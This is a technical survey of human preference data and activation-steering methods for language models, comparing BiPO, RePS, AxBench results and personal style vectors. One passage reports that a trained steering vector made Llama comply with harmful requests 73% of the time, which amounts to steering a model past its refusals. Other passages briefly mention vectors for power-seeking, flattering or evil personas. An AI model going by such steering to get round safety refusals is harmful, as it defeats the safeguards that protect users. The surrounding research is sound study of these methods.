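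Structured formatting did well across the datasets, as it did in Feedback Forensics, but preferences for informality varied. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favoured an informal tone with jokes and emoji, while annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF disliked it. In PRISM, this was the largest effect among the attributes that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Feedback Forensics, which uses a quite different method, also found that PRISM annotators preferred more polite and less casual language. Pooling all these datasets might make people seem indifferent to informality, because they like it in some settings and dislike it in others.

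Preferences also differ between individuals. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The annotators were less divided on every other attribute.

A dataset can only reveal a preference for an attribute that differs within its pairs. PRISM's 21 models produced answers that vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for answers with "diverse values". These answers differ in topic but have a fairly consistent style, so few of the pairs would show whether people prefer a warm tone to a cool one.

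People can also reject responses with a given attribute for reasons unrelated to how they feel about that attribute. Community Alignment annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose responses that emphasized environmental sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples the researchers examined, sustainability was irrelevant to the question. The same could happen with a style such as humour, which would look unpopular if models mostly used it in reply to serious questions.

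### What people say they want and what they reward

Asking people what they prefer seems easier than inferring it from their choices, and PRISM allows the two to be compared. Participants first rated how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including factuality, helpfulness, safety and creativity, and then scored actual answers from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote each one.

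Length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14. The survey had covered none of these attributes. Relevance to the prompt, the researchers' stand-in for helpfulness, added 3.69 points, while cautious phrasing, their stand-in for safety, made almost no difference.

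People who said they cared more about a quality didn't, on average, give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities therefore describe impressions of an answer, and these impressions correlate with concrete features of the text. For example, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so someone who asks for factual answers may end up rewarding long ones. The study doesn't establish whether length creates that impression or longer answers contain more facts.

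In participants' own comments, the researchers' software found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though it probably missed many. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. These results suggest asking users about concrete features such as length and layout when setting a style for them, because a list of abstract priorities reveals little about either.

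### What a model learns from preference pairs

Preference training could push a model towards style even if the people who built the dataset cared mainly about substance. To see whether this happens, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a model on preference pairs in a way that let them inspect what it had learned. They kept the weights of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, fixed and trained only an adapter, a single added layer of weights that reads the activation at layer 12. For each token, the adapter raises or lowers some features of an existing sparse autoencoder, and the decoder turns these adjustments into a vector:

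new activation = old activation + decoder(feature adjustments)

The adapter uses the same steering sum but computes a new vector for every token. On average, it adjusted 95 features at a time in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

The training pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback rated by a reward model, so they reflect human preferences only indirectly. The training objective, SimPO, is related to DPO. It compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and the loss falls as the preferred response's average rises relative to the rejected response's.

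The researchers then sorted the features into categories. "Alignment" features concern topics such as honesty, ethics and safety, while "style" features concern presentation. The adapter raised the share of style features among active features from 19% to about 50% in the 2B model (a 155% increase) and from 12% to about 42% in the 9B model (a 256% increase). The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the 2B model and 54% in the 9B model.

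A feature can be active without having much effect, so the researchers also switched off the adapter's adjustments to one category of features at a time, leaving the features in the model. They then measured the loss again.

| Preference loss (lower is better) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| No adjustments to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
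| No adjustments to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| No adjustments to either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

The categories contain different numbers of features, so the fair comparison is the increase in loss per feature. Removing the adjustment to a style feature raised the loss about 37 times as much as removing one to an alignment feature in the 2B model, and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the adapter fits the preference data mostly by changing presentation.

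The paper defines "style" more narrowly than most research on steering does. Its definition covers punctuation, capitalization, spacing, code layout, lists, headings, text length, and markers of formal or informal tone, but it treats emotions as content. The result therefore provides a lot of information about layout but very little about whether preference training makes a model warmer or more playful.

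The categories were also assigned automatically. One language model had written a description of each feature, without a score for accuracy, and another, DeepSeek V3, classified the descriptions. One of the researchers labelled 300 descriptions per category by hand. For style features in the 9B model, DeepSeek identified only 23 of the 67 that the researcher had marked, so the count of style features there is probably far too low. If we assume that every feature wrongly included in a category had no effect, the ratios shrink to about 22 and 3. Style features still matter more in both models, but the size of the gap in the 9B model is quite uncertain.

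More seriously, the adapter damaged the models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53% to 7% in the 2B model and from 76% to 0% in the 9B model. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model, the 9B model's win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 2B model ran its words together without spaces and filled the list with garbled titles. The adapter had learned to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, but not to write good responses. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving far from the original model.

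Training new adapters that couldn't change style features removed only some of the damage, so those features were part of the problem but clearly not all of it. The 9B model won 5.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 19% of the mathematics problems. The 2B model's score on a test of truthfulness rose from 56% to 60%, but it got even worse at mathematics.

### One fixed vector against the adapter

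For the 2B model, the same researchers also tested whether a fixed vector could replace the adapter. From 1,000 preference pairs, they computed the difference between the mean last-token activations of the preferred and rejected responses. Adding this vector to every token lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.64 at best. A version computed from sparse autoencoder features reached 5.39, and the adapter reached 2.58.

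Ferrao and colleagues conclude that one vector can't capture everything that makes a response preferable across many kinds of prompt. This is plausible, since the better answer may be a list for one prompt and a short apology for another. But their experiment put fixed vectors at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues found that the last token of a finished answer is a poor place to read a direction. The ordinary difference of means was also still improving at the highest strength Ferrao and colleagues tested, and they didn't train a vector on the preference pairs, which might have lowered the loss further. Their target was preference in general, which mixes many attributes, so the result doesn't show that a fixed vector is too weak for a single attribute such as formality.

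### From a named attribute to a direction

Suppose an analysis shows that the users of a service prefer informal answers. The formal and informal texts needed to compute an informality direction can come from a model given opposite instructions, as in the procedure of Subbiah and colleagues, or from the preference data itself. Responses from the preference data should be grouped by whether they are informal, not by whether they won, so an informal response that lost still belongs with the informal texts. With either source, the direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

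A WIMHF feature can't replace this step, even though it comes from a sparse autoencoder. Its decoder column is a vector in the space of OpenAI's embedding model, and the model we want to steer has a different activation space, so we can reuse only the feature's description.

The table shows how far each approach goes.

| Work | Starts from | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Preference pairs and a list of attributes | Scores for each attribute |
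| Kim and colleagues | Preference pairs and a list of attributes | System prompts for further training |
| Movva and colleagues | Preference pairs | Named attributes, used to correct or personalize preference data |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Preference pairs and an existing sparse autoencoder | An adapter that steers many features at once |
| Subbiah and colleagues | A list of attributes | One direction per attribute |
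| Diallo and colleagues | Texts sorted by style | One direction per style |

None of these works derives a named attribute from preference pairs and then finds an activation direction for it. Their methods fit together in principle, but an attribute that predicts human choices may not correspond to a usable direction in a given model.

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) find directions before naming them. They have a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, average the activations over each answer, and use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the answers vary most. Then they steer the model both ways along each direction, and a judge reads the results and names the difference, for example "formality" or "sarcasm". This method doesn't need preference data or contrasting texts.

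To test whether people would want to control these attributes, the researchers asked eight annotators to list the style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the discovered directions had a name close in meaning to one of the requests. When the researchers analysed embeddings of the same answers instead of the model's activations, the figure was 38%, and they found mostly length and shared vocabulary. The annotators also rated 75.6% of the names as mostly or highly accurate descriptions of the steered texts.

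The method's results depend heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35% of the directions matched a request, because the model's answers differed mainly in structure. The method also finds the styles in which a model's answers vary, whether or not anyone prefers them, so it would never find a direction for politeness in a model that always answers politely.

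## Training a direction on preference pairs

Averaging the activations of response pairs that differ in a named attribute takes the least compute of any way to get a direction. But it doesn't measure how the direction affects the model's own writing. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong.

Cao and colleagues examined the original form of contrastive activation addition, which uses multiple-choice questions. One question describes someone who has found buried gold worth billions and asks whether to claim it secretly (A) or tell the authorities (B). To get a wealth-seeking direction, the method puts "(A)" after the question, records the activation at that letter, and subtracts the activation at "(B)" when that answer is used instead. Cao and colleagues put "(A)" after the question, added the finished wealth-seeking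 vector, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. It wrote, "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone." The model advised against the answer it had been given, so its activation at that letter was a poor guide to wealth-seeking writing.

In their data on harmful requests, the continuation contradicted the answer placed in the prompt in nearly every training example. The model still refused every request when steered with the averaged vectors. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that the last token of a finished answer mostly reflects what the text already contains.

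### From DPO to BiPO

The alternative is to choose the vector by its effect on the probability of whole responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) already does this for a model's weights. In the standard form, which *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) writes out, the loss for one preference pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response])

gain = log-probability under the new model − log-probability under the original model

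The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss.

Cao and colleagues' method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), keeps this formula, but the new model is the original with a vector *v* added to every token's activation at one layer. Training adjusts only the entries of *v* and leaves the model's weights frozen. BiPO doesn't need the second copy of the model that DPO uses for comparison, because it can run the same model with and without the vector.

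Suppose β is 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues used, and a vector raises the log-probability of the target response by 2 and lowers that of the opposite response by 1. The gains differ by 2 − (−1) = 3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554. Without a vector, both gains are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The improvement is modest because β is small. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the gains would have to differ by about 22.5. Small changes per token can add up to a difference that large, since a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens.

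So far, nothing determines what happens when we subtract the vector. The later layers aren't linear, so −*v* might do something unrelated to the opposite behaviour. BiPO therefore picks a sign *d*, either +1 or −1, at random for each training step:

loss = −log σ(d × β × [gain of target response − gain of opposite response])

It computes both gains with *d* × *v* added. When *d* is −1, *v* is subtracted, and the loss falls if this makes the opposite response more probable. If −*v* lowers the target's log-probability by 2 and raises the opposite's by 1, the loss is again 0.554. If −*v* had the same effect as +*v*, the loss would be 0.854, which is higher than with no vector.

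Training starts with every entry of the vector *v* at zero. At each step, the program draws four pairs and a sign, computes the loss, works out how each entry affects the loss, and adjusts the entries slightly.

### What BiPO vectors did

Cao and colleagues trained vectors for four personas on 307 to 642 pairs each, using full written responses without answer letters. GPT-4 rated new answers from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, Llama's average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For wealth-seeking, the scores were 1.46, 1.89 and 1.25. On the harmful requests where averaging had failed, adding a BiPO vector made the model comply 73% of the time. Subtracting it reduced an adversarial attack's success rate from 16% to zero.

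These are large effects for one vector, but the targets are attitudes and compliance, which change the content of a response rather than its style. The comparison also favours BiPO somewhat, because averaging activations at an answer letter is one of the weaker averaging methods. Cao and colleagues also tested a second averaging method, which used free-form texts, and it too failed on the harmful requests.

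BiPO has done less well outside the original experiments. Mark Kurzeja and a co-author trained similar vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, and the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. After an update to the models, ordinary prompts worked so much better that the vectors no longer beat them, and the project ended.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods on more than a few hand-picked behaviours. It has 500 concepts for each model and layer it covers, taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that incorporate it, which serve as the positive training examples.

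At test time, the steered model answers ten unseen instructions per concept. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. So a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly or by producing a fluent answer that leaves it out. The researchers choose the steering strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

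AxBench's concepts include "terms related to apple trees" and references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so it mainly tests whether a method can get a model to mention something. Methods may rank differently at steering tone or formality.

### Reference-free preference steering

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that BiPO's objective was too weak for such concepts. An unsteered model is extremely unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, and BiPO measures only the change from that starting point. Suppose the bridge answer starts with a log-probability of −200 and the ordinary answer with −100. A vector that raises the first to −165 and leaves the second unchanged brings the BiPO loss down to 0.03. Further training can then reduce the loss very little, although the model still strongly favours the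 ordinary answer.

Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two steered probabilities directly:

adding score = weight × average log-probability per token of target response − average log-probability per token of ordinary response

The weight is the unsteered model's log-probability for the ordinary response minus its log-probability for the other response in the pair, with a minimum of 1. If these log-probabilities are −100 and −130, the weight is 30. Despite its name, the method still uses the original model, but only to give more weight to responses that are unlikely under that model. Averaging per token keeps long responses from dominating.

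RePS also treats the negative side differently. BiPO subtracts the vector, but RePS removes whatever the activation already contains along it. If the activation is (3, 1) and the vector is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). If the activation points away from the vector, RePS leaves it alone. A removing score, built like the adding score with the two responses swapped, is high when the ordinary response is more probable after this removal. The full loss is:

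loss = −log σ(adding score) − log σ(removing score)

This makes sense for the Golden Gate Bridge, which can be absent from a text but has no opposite. Subtracting a formality vector, however, should produce slang, so BiPO's symmetric version may suit many styles better.

Each concept has 72 training pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept. During training, the steering strength varies at random so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

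The table gives AxBench scores for single vectors. The Gemma-2 columns are for interventions at layer 20, and the Gemma-3 column uses a smaller set of 100 concepts. "Trained on target responses" means the vector was optimized to make those responses more probable, without using the rejected ones.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
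| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Trained on target responses | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | – |
| BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | – |

RePS performs best among the vectors but still worse than prompting. BiPO performs worse than the averaging method it was meant to improve on, which fits the suspicion that BiPO can't make unlikely behaviour likely.

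The rejected responses account for a fairly small part of the gain. RePS beats training on target responses alone by 0.104 on the 9B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. Varying the strength during training matters much more. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vector trained on target responses scored 0.024 on the 9B model when the training strength was fixed at 1, and 0.788 when it varied.

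The difference of means also scored low partly because of its data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the model to be steered wrote the negative ones in reply to different instructions. Subtracting their average activations would capture differences between the two models and the two sets of instructions, as well as the concept. RePS trained on matched pairs, so the scores in the table reflect differences in training data as well as in method.

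### Later results on AxBench

Several methods have since scored higher than prompting on the Gemma-2 models. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network that reads a description of the desired behaviour and produces a vector for it. It scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model. Bao and colleagues train the strength together with the direction, and add the vector to only four tokens of the prompt. With a preference loss, their method scored 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, where prompting scored 1.060, but only 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B.

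The best results so far come from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who imitate what a prompt does inside the model. They run the same response with and without a steering instruction and record how the activations differ. The difference turns out to be large at some tokens and close to zero at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore train a vector together with a small detector that sets the strength for each token:

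strength at a token = overall strength × ReLU(detector weights · activation + bias)

The method learns from successful prompted answers and doesn't need rejected ones. When applied at every layer, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model. The gain over prompting came from including the concept more fully, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

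Steering with sparse autoencoders has also improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and named features by how well they matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. These features scored close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA fine-tuning, but not close to its score for prompting.

### Confident directions

It takes less computation to keep the average but be more selective about which activations go into it. In a record of someone's preferred answers, many passages would look the same whoever preferred them, and their activations dilute the direction. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to filter these passages out.

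One method records activations over short runs of tokens, at one early layer, in texts from several users or styles. It trains a logistic regression to predict which user or style an activation came from, then applies the regression to new texts from the same groups. It averages the activations that the regression assigns to the target group with a probability above a threshold. During generation, it multiplies this average by a strength and adds the result to the activations at a run of tokens in the prompt.

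Raising the threshold doesn't always help. When Song and colleagues steered text towards sports, anger or fear, high thresholds reduced success because they left too few activations to represent the target. With a suitable threshold, the method steered topics more reliably than a plain average. However, they chose the threshold by looking at the results, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

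The style directions came from existing datasets split by their ratings, for example into responses rated high and low for verbosity. The resulting conciseness direction shortened the answers of both Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A direction derived from humour ratings evidently affected more than humour. It was used to steer Mistral's responses to 94 prompts asking it to express dissatisfaction, such as telling a friend to stop interrupting, and a judge found 63 of the steered responses less direct than the originals.

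This method doesn't optimize the vector's effect on the model's writing, so it doesn't solve the problem in the gold example. A classifier can label an activation with high confidence even when that activation has little influence on the next word.

### Pref-CTRL: a new edit for every token

All of these methods except *HyperSteer* and the detector from Heyman and Vandeputte add the same vector regardless of what the model is writing. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) computes a new edit at each token. It builds on RE-Control, an earlier method that trains a small network, the value function, to predict from the model's current state how good the finished response will be. A separate reward model supplies the ratings for training.

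During generation, the program asks how the value function's prediction would change if each number in the state were slightly higher, then moves the state in the direction that raises the prediction:

new edit = old edit + step size × gradient of the predicted value

It repeats this 100 times, then lets the model continue from the edited state. The language model's weights never change.

Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the training of the value function. The first uses preference pairs:

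margin loss = −log σ(value of preferred response − value of rejected response)

The first term of the loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with predicted values in place of gains in log-probability. The second term penalizes any gap between the predicted values of the model's own response and the preferred one, to discourage the network from giving extreme scores to odd text.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit, and had three judges compare its answers with the responses people preferred. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's answer.

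| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | 66.8% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| Pref-CTRL | 73.5% | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 71.8% | 70.7% | 56.3% |

Pref-CTRL's improvement over RE-Control depends heavily on the judge, and with GPT-5.1 it is practically zero. On HH-RLHF, the dataset about helpful and harmless answers, Pref-CTRL gained at most 1.3 percentage points with any judge, and DPO remained well ahead for Vicuna.

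An edit that varies with context could in principle suit general preferences, for which Ferrao and colleagues found that a fixed vector performed worse than a learned adapter. The added complexity is harder to justify for a single style. Such an edit also has no single direction that users can inspect or reverse.

### What training gains over averaging, and what it costs

Training a vector usually works better than averaging, but a good average can match it. In the fairest comparison available, Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, flattering or prone to making things up. They used questions and instructions from the same collection for both methods and compared trait scores at the steering strength where coherence was 80 out of 100. A single-layer vector trained on target responses scored 73 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 46 for averaging, and 88 in Llama-3.1-8B,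 compared with 50. In Qwen2.5-7B, the trained vector scored 70 and averaging scored 75.

A trained direction may work better than a difference of means, partly because a difference of means can contain components that the later layers ignore. Adding such components to the vector can't lower the training loss, so optimization tends not to add them.

Training a direction takes more computation than averaging and involves choosing more settings. Averaging only requires running the texts through the model once. BiPO went through its persona pairs 20 times on Llama, computing gradients back through the later layers at each step. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for each method on the smaller Gemma models and 168 on the larger ones. Training can also be unstable. *YaPO* (2026) reports that BiPO's accuracy fluctuates during training, and that learning the vector through sparse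 features makes progress smoother.

In the same experiments, averaged vectors often broke down above a strength of 0.5, while trained ones still worked at 1.5 or 2. These strengths aren't directly comparable, because the methods produce vectors of different lengths, and a longer vector gives a bigger push at the same strength.

A trained vector can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Bao and colleagues applied preference-trained vectors throughout the text, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93% to 4%. It was 67% when they applied the vector to only four prompt tokens, and 89% when they prompted for the same concept instead. Cao and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with accuracy staying within half a percentage point of the original 45.9%. But MMLU only requires the model to choose between given answers.

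### Pairs that differ in both style and quality

None of these training methods specifies which difference in a pair the vector should learn. If the formal response is also more accurate and detailed, a vector can lower the loss by making the model more formal, more detailed, or both.

Suppose moving the activations one unit along a formality direction widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses by 3, and moving them one unit along a perpendicular direction for detail widens it by 4. The mixture (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, widens the gap by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This is more than either direction alone, so optimizing a vector of length 1 will end up roughly there. We would call the result a formality vector, although its larger component is detail.

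Cao and colleagues trained their power-seeking vector on pairs that differed in attitude to power, but the vector seems to affect tone as well. When asked whether it would like to be President of the United States, the unsteered model declined in measured prose. With the vector subtracted at double strength, its refusal included "Honestly" and three exclamation marks.

Song and colleagues used 99 prompts expressing negative emotions, such as feeling betrayed, and found that steering towards conciseness sometimes raised the judge's helpfulness score slightly. They attribute this to a bias towards short answers in the judge. The concise responses in the training data may also have been better, in which case the direction would partly represent quality. Their scores are consistent with both explanations.

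General preference data make the problem worse. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informal language, so a value function trained on their preferences, like the one in Pref-CTRL, could push outputs towards slang as well as relevance.

To remove this correlation from the data, we can have one model write both responses in each pair with the same facts and length, then discard pairs in which one response is clearly better. If that isn't practical, we can make the formal response the more detailed one in half the pairs and the less detailed one in the other half. In the example above, half the pairs would then give (3, 4) and half (3, −4), and their average, (3, 0), represents only formality.

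## Learning one writer's style from past texts

When we want to imitate one writer, we usually have only that person's emails, posts or reviews to learn from. Nobody has rewritten each text in a different style, and the writer has never listed the attributes that make the texts recognizable. Many people also return to the same few subjects, so a favourite subject can be mistaken for part of the style.

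*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of news headlines. One contributor writes about keeping children safe and likes headlines with a colon, such as "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process". The colon and "Tips for" are style, while child safety is the subject. An average of the model's activations on this person's headlines would contain both, so steering with it might bring children into a headline about football.

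A common alternative is retrieval, in which a program finds the past texts closest in meaning to the new request and puts them in the prompt. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that retrieval finds texts on the same topic, which don't necessarily show the writer's style. For an article about teenagers' safety online, a retrieval program ranked "Internet Predators: Parents, Monitor Your Children!" first and the nanny headline sixteenth. The nanny headline came first when Zhang and colleagues ranked the headlines by similarity to the writer's style vector.

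### StyleVector: subtracting a neutral version

StyleVector, a method from Zhang and colleagues, compares each of a writer's past texts with a neutral one that GPT-3.5 writes from the same input, such as an article that needs a headline. The model to be steered, Llama-2-7B-chat, processes the input twice, followed once by the writer's text and once by the neutral text. Subtracting the neutral text's activation at the last token from that of the writer's text gives one difference per past text. As with other matched pairs, the subject should largely cancel out.

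There are three ways to combine the differences. The simplest is to average them. The second is to train a logistic regression to distinguish the person's texts from the neutral ones and use its weights as the vector. The third is to use principal component analysis to find the line along which the differences are largest.

These methods can give very different vectors. Suppose three past texts give the differences (1, 4), (1, −4) and (1, 0). The first entry might be the writer's habit of using colons, which appears in all three, and the second might be enthusiasm, which depends on the subject. The average is (1, 0), which keeps only the colon habit. Principal component analysis, in the form used here, gives (0, 1), because the squares of the second entries sum to 32 and those of the first to only 3. It also leaves the sign undetermined, so the researcher has to choose between (0, 1) and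 (0, −1). In practice, all three methods improved on the unsteered model, and Zhang and colleagues used the average for their main results.

### What StyleVector achieved

The experiments covered six tasks from two public benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP, with about 1,500 to 4,600 people per task. Depending on the task, the average history per person ranged from 18 tweets to 287 headlines. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure word overlap with the person's actual text on a scale from 0 to 1. "Retrieval" means putting two of the person's past texts in the prompt, and "adapter" means fine-tuning a separate LoRA for each person.

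| Task | No personalization | Retrieval | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of papers | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.297 |
| Reddit posts | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| Product reviews | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| News headlines | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Titles of papers | 0.234 | 0.209 | 0.235 | 0.258 |
| Tweets | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.304 |

On average, StyleVector scored about 8% higher on word overlap than the unsteered model. It helped most with tweets and reviews and hardly at all with abstracts. Word overlap is an indirect measure of style, though, because guessing the content correctly also raises it.

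The clearest advantage of a vector over an adapter is that it needs less storage and preparation time. A vector takes up 0.01 MB per person, compared with 17 MB for an adapter. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds, while training an adapter took one to two minutes.

One weakness is that every difference is between text by GPT-3.5 and text by a human. Part of the vector may therefore just make the output more human-like, which could raise the overlap for any writer. A classifier could separate people's texts from the neutral ones at every layer, but it might have done so by recognizing GPT-3.5's writing.

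Two results from Zhang and colleagues are better evidence that the vectors capture individual habits. When they grouped people by their vectors, one group contained several writers who ended headlines with labels such as "(PHOTOS)". They also had GPT edit the child-safety writer's old headlines and then recomputed the vector. With the original vector, the model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". With the vector from headlines with added exclamation marks, the model wrote "Tips for Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: A Must-Read for Parents!" With the vector from headlines without colons, it wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". The subject stayed the same and the punctuation followed the edited headlines, though this is only one writer.

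*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) has the steered model write the neutral version, so the difference is measured from that model's default style. It also trains a network to predict an author's vector from three abstracts, so steering toward a new author doesn't require neutral versions.

### SteerX: choosing the words that reflect the person

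Much of what a person writes is ordinary connecting text that anyone might have written. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove it before computing the vector. They measure how much the person's other texts help a model predict each token:

effect of a token = log-probability given the person's other texts − log-probability without them

Suppose the other reviews raise the probability of "gem" from 0.5% to 2%. The effect is log 4, or about 1.39. This is above the threshold of 1 that Zhao and colleagues used for reviews, so the token is kept. If the probability of "the" rises from 50% to 55%, the effect is only about 0.10, so the token is dropped.

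The name of a favourite actor would probably stay too, because the person's other reviews make it more likely. The calculation therefore picks out the person's usual subjects as well as their style.

Next, a language model turns the selected tokens into a fluent description of the writer, for example that they give star ratings and mix general impressions with specific details. SteerX uses the activations for this description as a second source:

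vector = average of [*w* × (person's text − neutral text) + (1 − *w*) × (description − neutral text)]

For reviews, *w* was 0.4, and for Reddit posts it was 0.1, so the description had most of the influence. The comparison is slightly odd because a description of a reviewer isn't a review, so the difference between them will also reflect the different kinds of text.

Zhao and colleagues also combined their method with context steering, which compares the model's scores for the next token with and without the person's texts, then amplifies the difference. Context steering does not change the activations. The table gives METEOR scores for the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the 100 people with the longest histories in each dataset. In every row after the first, the prompt includes two retrieved texts.

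| Method | Reviews, 8B | Reviews, 14B | Posts, 8B | Posts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past texts | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Retrieved texts only | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
| StyleVector | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| SteerX with StyleVector | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| Context steering | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.224 |
| SteerX with context steering | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.233 |

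Most of the improvement comes from the retrieved texts. Adding StyleVector to them changed the score by at most 0.002 for reviews and lowered it for posts. SteerX then added 0.004 with the smaller model and almost nothing with the larger one. Its gains were bigger with context steering, which doesn't produce a style direction.

### FleetPilot: a different direction for each request

The same person may give a personal essay a wistful headline and a film review a punchy one, and averaging that person's texts into a single direction blurs the two styles. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores separate directions for each past text and selects among them when a new request arrives.

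Their method, FleetPilot, also changes the contrast. It runs the same past request and real response through the model twice, once after related texts by the same person and once after texts by other people. Because the response is identical in both runs, any difference in its activations must come from the context. This avoids comparing a human's text with a machine's. But only the person's own texts are chosen for relevance, so topic can still affect the difference, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

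For a new request, the program finds the most similar past entries and averages their directions. It then makes two additions within a layer. The first changes the activation after the attention step, and the feed-forward network processes this changed activation. The second changes the feed-forward network's output:

1. activation after attention = usual value + α × first direction
2. feed-forward output = network applied to the new activation + β × second direction
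3. activation after the layer = sum of the two results

Retrieved past texts stay in the prompt as well. Du and colleagues tested 200 people per dataset and gave the other personalized methods past texts too. These are the METEOR scores:

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| No past texts | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Past texts in the prompt (best result) | 0.127 | 0.256 |
| Adapter for each person | 0.135 | 0.258 |
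| StyleVector | 0.135 | 0.255 |
| FleetPilot with one addition, after the whole layer | 0.137 | 0.256 |
| FleetPilot with both additions | 0.147 | 0.261 |

FleetPilot scored only 0.001 to 0.002 higher than StyleVector when it added a direction only once, after the whole layer. Most of its advantage appeared when it added directions in both places, so these results are weak evidence that choosing a new direction for each request helps. For abstracts, over 90% of the total gain came from putting past texts in the prompt.

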